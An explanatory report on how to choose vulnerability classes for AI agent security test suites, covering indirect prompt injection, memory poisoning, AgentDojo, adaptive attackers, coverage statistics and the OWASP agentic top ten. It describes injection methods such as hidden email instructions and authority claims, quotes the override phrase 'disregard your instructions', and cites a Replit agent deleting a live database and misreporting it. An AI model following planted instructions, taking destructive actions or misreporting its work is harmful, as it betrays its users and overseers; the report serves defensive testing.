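# Which vulnerability classes an AI agent security test suite must cover

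## Agents, attacks and security test suites

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent can send an email itself, for example, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to use or ignore. This makes agents worth attacking, because anyone who can steer the model's output can act with the agent's permissions. A security test suite for an agent is a collection of attacks that developers or outside testers run against it to see which succeed. A good score means little unless the reader knows which attacks the suite includes.

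### The agent loop

For years people used the word "agent" for many different things. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and a tool is any function, such as a web search, that the surrounding program executes when the model requests it.

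Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) describe the steps of the loop in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. The program first assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model takes in this context and produces text, a tool request, or both. The program carries out any tool request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches its step limit.

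The model keeps nothing between calls. All it has to work with is the context, which the program rebuilds for each call. Long-term memory can be built from two tools, one that stores notes and one that retrieves them, so a sentence stored in one conversation can enter the context of an unrelated conversation weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists this delay as one of the differences between attacks on agents and attacks on a model that only answers questions.

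Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects an AI application to separate programs, called servers, which offer it tools and information. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). In July 2026, the protocol's official blog reported that MCP's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

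One example is an office assistant that works for one employee. It reads and sends email, edits a calendar, searches the web, keeps a long-term memory and uses two tool servers that other companies run. It cannot run code and does not direct other agents. Even in this modest design, most of the text that enters the assistant's context comes from people other than the employee. Its attack surface, all the places where an attacker can reach or influence it, includes the inbox, calendar invitations, every web page that a search returns, the stored memories and whatever the two servers send back. A stranger's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the context, because text from someone with no authority over the assistant then sits alongside the employee's own requests.

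### Why instructions and data mix

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The email tool returns the message, the program adds it to the context, and the model produces its next output from the whole context. That output may be a summary or a request to send the contract.

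In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. An attacker who sends instructions straight to the agent is using direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the indirect form.

SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s, is a similar problem in older software. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of database code instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input arrives, so that the database can only treat the input as a value.

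*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know web security well. A database engine handles instructions differently from data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this difference to ordinary language lacking a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from values.

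Developers use special markers to label which text in the context came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give tool output less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models to detect which source a model attributes a piece of text to. They found that style outweighs the label, so a model internally represents a passage in a tool result as a user's request if it sounds like one.

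There is also a mathematical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

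P = ½ (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With a TV of 0.9, the best possible guess about whether text is trusted is still wrong 5% of the time. The error falls to zero only when the two kinds of text never share a representation. They do share representations at the model's input, because words like "you" and "should" occur in both and the model converts each word the same way regardless of its source.

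Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has already blended each word with its surroundings. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible but don't prove it. The theorem also rules out only perfect prevention inside the model, so a model could still resist nearly every attack. And it does not apply where a mechanism outside the model controls which actions go ahead. If the office assistant's mail program blocks contracts from leaving the company regardless of the model's output, the hidden line in the stranger's email achieves nothing. Testers therefore need to attack the whole agent, including the ordinary software around the model.

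Bazinska and colleagues describe weaknesses like prompt injection as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", since the model is useful because it follows instructions in plain language. An ordinary flaw can usually be repaired and the repair tested, but a passed prompt injection test shows only that one wording failed against one version of the agent on one occasion. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase endlessly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that even the same attack can have different results, because a model's output can vary between attempts.

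### What a security test consists of

A security test needs an attacker with stated powers, an entry point through which the attack reaches the agent, a goal, and an oracle, which is the check that decides whether the attack succeeded. For the office assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can only send email. The entry point is the inbox, the goal is to get a contract sent to an outside address, and the oracle is a script that searches the outgoing mail for the contract's text. The tester also has to put a contract where the assistant can find it and give the assistant an innocent task that leads it to open the stranger's message.

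*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 attack scenarios built on ten open-source agent applications, adds an explicit security policy, which is the rule that a successful attack breaks. The policy is needed because whether forwarding a contract counts as a breach, for example, depends on who may see the contract. In one scenario, a shopping agent reads product reviews and summarises a customer's recent orders. The attacker is a seller who can post a review but cannot see the orders, and who wants the agent to email them the customer's data. The oracle checks the outgoing mail for actual customer data and does not rely on the agent's own account, because an agent can report a leak that never happened or leak data without saying so. Zhou and colleagues take a failed attack to show only that the attacker did not cause a breach under those conditions, so the agent may still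 be insecure.

Vulnerability classes help testers organise a suite of hundreds of tests. Each class is a group of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness and call for the same kind of test and defence. Indirect prompt injection is one example. The tests for one class make up a test module, which testers can add, replace or rerun without changing the rest of the suite. People disagree somewhat about how to divide attacks into classes, and the widely used list from the security organisation OWASP is only one way to do it.

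AgentDojo, an early benchmark for agent security, shows how large a set of tests can grow within a single class. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

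| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Fixed code then checks the state of the simulated environment, for instance whether money has moved to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Their attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

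The benchmark has grown and remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 task-goal pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in its four settings.

All 629 original cases test indirect prompt injection. The user's task and the attacker's goal vary, but the attack always arrives in data that a tool returns. CAISI later added cases in which the attacker's goal is to run a malicious program, steal a user's files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. Its testers frequently got the agent to do all three. These additions filled a real gap in the list of goals, but the benchmark still tested only one vulnerability class. The office assistant, which runs no code, would need only some of them.

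### Where coverage comes from

Software testers developed the idea of covering classes long before AI agents existed. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test examples from each group. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes this standard approach, called partition testing. For a program that sorts lists, a tester might separate empty lists, lists with one item, lists of 2 to 100 items and anything longer. A tester who puts 2 to 100 into one group assumes that a list of seven items would expose a fault as well as a list of fifty. That assumption can be wrong, and a tester who learns that the program allocates memory in blocks of 256 would do better to set group boundaries around 256.

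Ostrand and Balcer wanted a test suite to cover every function and test each one thoroughly.

Two years later, Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, challenged the idea that passing tests justifies confidence. Using theoretical models, they concluded that partition testing as usually practised had little value for gaining confidence, and that it was more valuable when testers drew the groups narrowly around expected failures. Their criticism applies directly to coverage criteria, which they classed as methods for gaining confidence rather than for finding faults.

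Vulnerability classes have the advantage of corresponding to expected failures, but they are broad, and models respond differently to attacks within the same class. A model that ignores a crude "disregard your instructions" may well act on a polite request written in the user's style. Passing one test per class would therefore justify very little confidence, even if the suite covered every class.

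A report of coverage should also state what the figure is a share of. Coverage of classes is the share of relevant vulnerability classes that a suite exercises, and coverage of system parts is the share of the agent's components and entry points that it exercises. The number of tests doesn't measure either kind of coverage. Suppose the office assistant has six parts: email, calendar, web search, memory and the two tool servers. A suite that sends it 600 hostile emails, all attempting indirect prompt injection, covers one class and one part. If the same 600 attempts were spread evenly across the parts, the suite would cover all six parts but still only one class. Any relevant class or part that no valid test exercises is a coverage gap.

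Testers need to know which vulnerability classes a suite must cover for a given agent and how to find the ones they have left out.

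## Why an untested class limits confidence

An attacker who wants the office assistant to leak a contract can try any kind of attack and needs only one that works, so the developer has to defend against all of them. If the developer has tested five kinds thoroughly and three not at all, good results for the five are little evidence of how the assistant would handle the other three.

### The weakest class sets the limit

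Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this argument as an inequality. For a given agent, let R(c) be its survival rate in class c, meaning the share of test scenarios in which it holds out against the best attacker who uses only attacks from that class. Let C be the set of all classes that matter, and S the smaller set that a suite tests. Then

min { R(c) : c in S } ≥ min { R(c) : c in C }

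An agent's lowest survival rate among the tested classes can't be lower than its lowest among all classes. If the suite leaves out the class where the agent is weakest, the agent's worst result will look better than it is.

Suppose the office assistant resists attack in 97% of scenarios with direct prompt injection, 90% with indirect prompt injection, and only 60% with memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false note stored for later conversations. A suite that tests only the two kinds of injection reports a worst case of 90%, when the true figure is 60%. Another thousand injection tests would make the 90% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. Many benchmarks report an average, which here would be 93.5%, even further from the true worst case.

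The inequality holds for any division of attacks into classes, whether or not the classes are independent. Damianakis and Psounis apply it to six ways of constructing the text of an injection, all within the vulnerability class of indirect prompt injection. They use it to illustrate why coverage matters, but in practice they report the share of techniques that succeeded at least once.

Even the true minimum survival rate across all classes can overstate the assistant's security, because attackers can try more than one class. If two classes each defeat the assistant in 10% of scenarios, with no overlap, its survival rate is 90% against each class. But an attacker who tries both succeeds in 20% of scenarios.

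However, a real attacker may not know which class is the weakest. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that an outsider rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks getting caught with every failed attempt. The worst-class figure is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to one agent in one week. It is suited to judging a claim that the agent is secure, because that claim has to hold even against an attacker who gets lucky or has learned from somebody else what works.

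### A worked example

The inequality does not give the size of the overstatement. Estimating that requires some idea of how likely the agent is to have a weakness in the untested classes.

Take an agent for which eight classes matter. The developer has tested five, and each has a remaining 2% chance of a serious weakness. The other three are untested, at 20% each. If the classes are independent, the chance that none of the eight has a serious weakness is

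0.98⁵ × 0.80³ ≈ 0.46

The developer can then spend further effort in several ways:

| Change | Chance of no serious weakness |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Halve the risk in all five tested classes | 49% |
| Remove all risk from the five tested classes | 51% |
| Bring one untested class down to 2% | 57% |
| Bring all three untested classes down to 2% | 85% |

Perfect knowledge of the five tested classes would add about five percentage points. Ordinary testing of a single new class adds about ten.

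A rough calculation also suggests that attack attempts often reduce risk more in an untested class than in those already tested. If an untested class has a 20% chance of containing a serious weakness, and such a weakness would let 20% of attempts through, then by Bayes' theorem twelve failed attempts lower the chance of a weakness to just under 2%. Halving the risk in a class that already stands at 2% takes four more failed attempts, so doing this for all five tested classes takes twenty. The developer would make more attempts for about a quarter of the risk reduction. The weaknesses left in a well-tested class are also probably hard to trigger, so further attempts there would find even less. However, the calculation leaves out the work of building the new test module, which may be far greater than the work of running it.

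The 20% is the figure most open to dispute, because it is a judgement about classes for which nobody has results and the conclusion depends on it. Bringing one new class down to 2% reduces total risk more than halving the risk in all five tested classes only if the new class started above about 7%. A developer with good reason to think an untested class is nearly safe, for instance because the agent has hardly any of the features such attacks need, might do better to keep testing the others.

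### What a run of failed attacks shows

Passed tests support a conclusion about the class they belong to, and the rule of three quantifies it. If n attack attempts all fail, then with 95% confidence the true success rate is below about 3/n. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

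In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/129, or about 2.3%. That is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

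Even a low success rate per attempt can let a patient attacker succeed. Suppose 150 hostile emails to the office assistant have all failed, so the upper limit on the success rate is 2%. If the true rate were 2%, a stranger who sent 35 emails would have about an even chance of getting one through, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

The rule assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail almost indefinitely in others.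 A tester therefore learns less from a hundred variations on one hostile email than from a hundred different situations. Newer models do much better. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 5, the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder.

If a suite never tests a class, n is zero and the rule gives no limit for that class. The rule also gives no limit for an attacker who changes method, because it bounds only the success rate of the attacks in the test. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the target's behaviour, raised the success rate against the defences of Google's older Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences that found a larger increase. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but once attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks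 succeeded against most of them.

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, found something similar when they ran several automated attackers against an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash in the AgentDojo settings. Three of the attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, while their own attacker, ASPIRE, succeeded in 52.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the published attackers had to work with fixed user tasks, whereas ASPIRE also wrote the innocent request that leads the agent to the planted text and chose what harm to aim for. An outsider usually can't choose what the user asks, so 52.4% doesn't estimate everyday risk. But a developer who had seen only the near-zero results could have applied the rule of three correctly and still not known that a different attacker would succeed far more often.

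### How much a narrow search misses

He and colleagues also examined what each of ASPIRE's two components contributed. Both are built on language models. The Explore component proposes tests of consequences, entry points and routes through the agent that earlier tests have neglected. The Exploit component reworks promising attacks and checks whether successful ones also work elsewhere. Each component proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds.

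He and colleagues count a unique vulnerability each time a new combination of harmful consequence, injection method and injection location succeeds at least once. A fake action item in a calendar event that triggers an unauthorised email would be one such combination. Their attack success rate is the share of executed tests that cause the intended harm.

| Search | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
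|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit-only search had a higher success rate than the Explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It worked only on candidates from an initial inspection of the agent, so it kept succeeding in the same few places.

The same split appears when He and colleagues add defences. A detector called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while a defence called MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% against PI-Guard's 12.5%. A developer who compared the two on success rate alone would therefore choose PI-Guard, even though it removed fewer vulnerabilities. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

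These counts depend on how finely one divides the methods and consequences, and a finer division would produce larger counts. All the attacks are also indirect prompt injections, so the experiment directly shows only that a search within one vulnerability class can score well and still miss most of what that class contains. It supports the argument about separate classes only by analogy, although attacks with less in common are unlikely to be easier to find by accident.

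Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash bear more directly on the inequality because they compare a general adaptive attacker with one limited to turn injection. In turn injection, the planted text imitates the formatting that marks a new turn in a conversation. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, the general attacker failed in 60% of scenarios, while the attacker limited to turn injection failed in only 36%. Damianakis and Psounis report both figures, citing Google DeepMind's safety and security report for a later model, Gemini 4 Argon.

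The general attacker could also use turn injection, so a perfect search would have broken at least as many scenarios as the restricted attacker did. The general attacker evidently spent its attempts on other techniques. A survival rate against a general attacker is thus only an upper limit on how well the model would do against an attacker who had settled on the right technique. Automated attackers also tend to favour a few techniques. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiments, over 99% of the most effective attacker's successes included a claim to authority.

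Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, described a significant leap in the models' robustness to prompt injection. That is compatible with the 36%, since a model can improve greatly on average and still have one bad weakness. Argon does better than 3.8 Flash on all of Google's injection tests, according to thezvi's commentary on the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon follows hidden instructions 0.7% of the time. That single figure can't show whether the remaining failures are spread across many techniques or come mostly from one.

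A model's vulnerabilities are sometimes concentrated in one class. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark it did worse than Anthropic's larger models, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, 2026). Without the graphical scenarios, that benchmark would have made the model look considerably safer. For the office assistant, which never operates a screen, that result would also have been more accurate. The minimum therefore has to be taken over the classes that matter for the agent being tested.

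### Whether resistance carries over

The eight classes probably aren't independent, although the worked example treated them as if they were. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in emails may also distrust them on web pages, so good results in one class can be some evidence about another.

In the example, if the tested classes resemble the untested ones, the five good results should already have lowered the 20% estimate, which weakens the case for testing the new classes. The case is stronger if the untested classes resemble one another. If a single flaw made either all three weak or none of them, the overall chance of no serious weakness would start at 72% instead of 46%. Testing that lowered the chance of weakness in any one of the three to 2% would raise that overall chance to 89%, because the same results would apply to the other two.

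Damianakis and Psounis collect mixed evidence on how far resistance to one kind of attack carries over to others. Models trained with a method called SecAlign on only two simple types of injection also resisted stronger attacks they hadn't seen, but adaptive attackers later broke the method's successor, Meta-SecAlign. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules, found that training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training set. It also found that a more varied training set improves resistance to new attacks, even if the set is no larger.

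Training a model against some attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, and most of these attacks followed two templates. After this training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Damianakis and Psounis, citing the model's system card (Anthropic's own account of its tests), report that training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the conversation. One plausible explanation is that the model learned where suspicious text comes from rather than what it looks like. Pasted text arrives in the user's own message, where following instructions is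 normally right.

The overall results barely showed this weakness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar or better performance than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation it includes. But the card's summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. The weakness also seems to have persisted after the early versions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers using the released model, lists following instructions inside pasted text as a problem they may see and advises them to mark such text.

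An employee might paste a supplier's letter into the office assistant and ask for a reply. A suite modelled on AgentDojo, which plants attacks only in tool results, would not test for an attack in that letter. It would have recorded the new training as an improvement, even though the same training made the assistant more vulnerable to attacks in pasted text. A developer who became more confident about this untested class because of the better results should have become less confident.

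Similar gaps appear outside prompt injection. In pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in graphical interfaces, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in such settings. The harmful requests came from the user, not from planted text, so the case is more relevant to transfer between settings in general than to injection.

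These results show that resistance carries over best between similar attacks, but testers cannot yet assume that it will for any given pair of classes. A tester who wants to infer resistance in an untested class from results in a tested one needs evidence about that pair. Running a dozen attempts in the untested class would often be the easiest way to get it.

### Where more tests in a covered class are worth more

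Individual results still matter. One successful attack, if the oracle is sound, disproves a claim such as "no stranger's email can make the assistant send a contract outside the company", however many other tests the assistant has passed. Even a thousand failed attacks give the claim only some support.

The lowest survival rate that a suite measures is an upper limit on the true worst case, because an untested class could have a lower one. A developer who requires at least 90% and measures 36% in the first class tested can reject the agent without testing any others. A narrow suite can therefore show that an agent is insecure, but it can't show that the agent is safe.

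Classes the suite already covers also need retesting when the agent changes. Training made early versions of Opus 5.5 more vulnerable to attacks through pasted text, so any earlier good result in that class would no longer have been valid, and a developer relying on it would not have noticed.

Classes also differ in how much harm they can do, so counting them can mislead. Two untested classes might each have a 20% chance of a serious weakness, where an attack on the first leaks a contract at a cost of $500,000 and an attack on the second runs up a $1,000 usage bill. Reducing the chance to 2% lowers the expected loss by $90,000 for the first class (18% of $500,000) and by $180 for the second. Yet both changes add one class to the count, and both raise the chance that no class has a serious weakness by the same amount.

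Large enough stakes can reverse the argument. Suppose a class that the developer has already tested still has a 2% chance of a weakness, and an attack there could cost $10 million. If more testing would halve that risk, it would reduce the expected loss by $100,000, which is more than testing the contract class would save, so the developer should keep testing the covered class. This calculation needs estimates of both probability and harm, and the estimates for untested classes will be rough. Even rough estimates are better than simply counting classes, which assumes that all classes matter equally.

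### Confidence as the removal of doubts

*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a way of reasoning about confidence in safety engineering that fits this problem well. It draws on Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow as evidence removes reasons to doubt it. More cases that agree with the claim add little if they leave the same doubts in place.

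Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call a reason for doubt a defeater. For example, the claim that a stranger cannot make the office assistant send a contract outside the company might rest on 600 hostile emails that all failed. A *rebutting* defeater is a way the claim could be false, such as a web page that plants a false note in the assistant's memory. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Here, the script that searches outgoing mail for the contract's text would miss a contract sent as an image. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound. The 600 emails may all have used fixed wording, for example, while a real attacker would adapt.

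Another 600 emails of the same kind would remove none of these doubts. Testing the memory would remove the first, an oracle that also reads images would remove the second, and an adaptive attacker would partly remove the third. Two of these three improvements belong to a class that the suite already covers. The advice to prefer new classes therefore needs qualifying, because there can still be serious doubts about how well the suite tested a covered class. Repeating similar tests adds little in either a new class or a covered one, because it leaves such doubts in place.

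Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein record confidence as two numbers, the doubts removed and the doubts identified. If each class counts as one doubt, confidence in the eight-class agent would be 5|8. They keep the numbers separate so that a reader can see how many doubts remain. This is more practical than the probability calculation because nobody has to invent a figure like 20% for a class without results.

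One drawback of the pair is that it counts a doubt about a $1,000 bill the same as a doubt about a $10 million loss, so a developer still has to weigh the remaining doubts by the harm behind them. It also counts each doubt as either removed or not, although each tested class in the example still had a 2% risk. The second number includes only the doubts somebody has thought of. If a researcher publishes a ninth class of attack that applies to the agent, 5|8 becomes 5|9, and the developer has four open doubts instead of three, even though the agent is the same and no test has failed.

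## Ways to divide attacks into classes

A tester can give a score such as 5|8 only after somebody has divided the possible attacks into eight classes. Another tester might divide the same attacks into six or twenty classes, and the score would change even though the agent and its tests had not.

In one attack on the office assistant, a stranger sends an email with a hidden passage worded like a company notice. The passage tells the assistant to remember that a copy of every supplier contract goes to an outside auditor. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the passage and stores the instruction in long-term memory. Three weeks later, the employee asks it to send a contract to a supplier. The assistant retrieves the instruction and also sends a copy to the "auditor", who is the attacker.

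A tester can sort this attack by at least five features. A test suite organized by only one of them can look complete and still have large gaps.

| Feature | The poisoned email | What a suite sorted by this feature can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Leak contracts | It could try every goal through emails and never use a web page |
| Entry route | The inbox | It could try every route with the same crude wording |
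| Technique | A false claim of authority | It could try every wording in pursuit of one goal |
| Component attacked | Email tool and memory | It could test the memory only within a single conversation |
| Time | Three weeks, across conversations | It could test delayed attacks through emails and never through a tool server |

Researchers have built schemes around all of these features but have not settled on one. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts more than a dozen taxonomies of prompt injection and jailbreaks, organised around incompatible features. It also surveys more than 20 public collections of injection attacks, none of which uses a standard set of categories.

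### A list of priorities

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) lists what OWASP describes as the most critical security risks facing AI agents. The risk names below come from the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and the examples come from Sotiropoulos's slides, *Agentic Security* (2026).

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
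|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Crafted text changes what the agent is trying to do | A hidden prompt in an email thread makes Microsoft's Copilot send old messages and attachments to an outsider |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | A request to "clean old items" leads an agent to delete valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | A low-privilege agent inherits an access token, and an attacker uses it to make private code public |
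| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or server from another party is malicious or compromised | Malicious metadata makes a code-hosting tool return output that the agent treats as its next instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early agent, runs a script from an attacker's web page and breaks out of its container |
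| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory or context misleads later work | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives other agents' instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads a chain of security agents to shut down a healthy network |
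| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds reliable | An assistant reports that a payment passed its checks, and an employee approves a fraud |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | A coding agent at the software company Replit deletes a live database and gives misleading answers about it |

These entries classify attacks by different features. ASI04 is about where an attack comes from, ASI06 about the component it corrupts, ASI08 about how far the damage spreads, and ASI09 about who gets deceived. Many attacks therefore fit several entries. In the payment example for ASI09, the false assurance comes from poisoned memory, which would also make it a case of ASI06. The Replit example had no attacker, since the agent invented a maintenance task. It was a serious failure, but a security test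 needs an attacker with a goal, so a tester could not reproduce it as it happened.

Overlaps like these matter little in a list of priorities. OWASP calls the list a starting point, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that they designed the entries to respond to real incidents. In its press release (2025), OWASP credits more than 100 contributors. Incidents and expert opinion are a sensible basis for deciding what to test first. However, a risk that just missed the top ten may be nearly as serious as the last one included, and a selection that relies on incidents favours attacks that somebody has noticed. OWASP also keeps a separate taxonomy of agentic threats, and Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to it.

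OWASP's older top ten for language model applications has an entry called Unbounded Consumption, which includes attacks that run up computing costs. No entry on the agentic list has a similar name. A tester who wrote one module for each agentic entry could therefore report full coverage without checking whether a stranger's email can run up the office assistant's usage bill.

### Goals crossed with defences

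In a complete partition, every attack belongs to exactly one class. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) tried to build one from the research literature. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. They merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 groups, and could file nearly all of these under 507 narrow categories. They designed the categories themselves, and 106 of them contain no attack from the papers. One of the 106 is prompt injection through a calendar invitation, which they included because an attack can be possible, or known elsewhere, without appearing in the papers they collected.

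Each category has a place in a matrix that crosses four targets with six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to think of threats. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Iyer and colleagues match four of these to targets:

- Safety and alignment bypass (tampering) gets the model to produce content that its training should prevent.
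- System and tool hijacking (elevation of privilege) gets it to take unauthorised actions.
- Information exfiltration (information disclosure) extracts private data.
- Service disruption (denial of service) makes the system slow, expensive or useless.

They leave spoofing (posing as somebody else) and repudiation (denying an action) out of the matrix because they consider neither applicable to attacks on a model in use. That is doubtful for agents, because the fake agent in OWASP's example for ASI07 is a plain case of spoofing.

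Iyer and colleagues define each of the six techniques by an ideal defence that would stop it. The table swaps the rows and columns of their matrix and gives the number of narrow categories in each cell.

| Technique | Defence that would stop it | Safety bypass | Hijacking | Exfiltration | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always ranks instructions correctly by authority | 78 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
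| Persuasion and deception | Alignment training that withstands social manipulation | 108 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | A model that sees through every encoding or disguise | 125 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound | 53 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect injection | A model that always separates system, user and outside text | 0 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| Model internals | Protections in the model's architecture | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

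A tester can mark the cells of such a table that a suite exercises. The table then serves as a coverage matrix, which crosses two ways of classifying attacks so that unmarked cells show what is untested. The counts in this table measure how finely Iyer and colleagues divided each area, not how dangerous the attacks are, and they partly reflect how much researchers have written about each area. Safety bypass holds 74% of the categories because so many papers are about jailbreaks.

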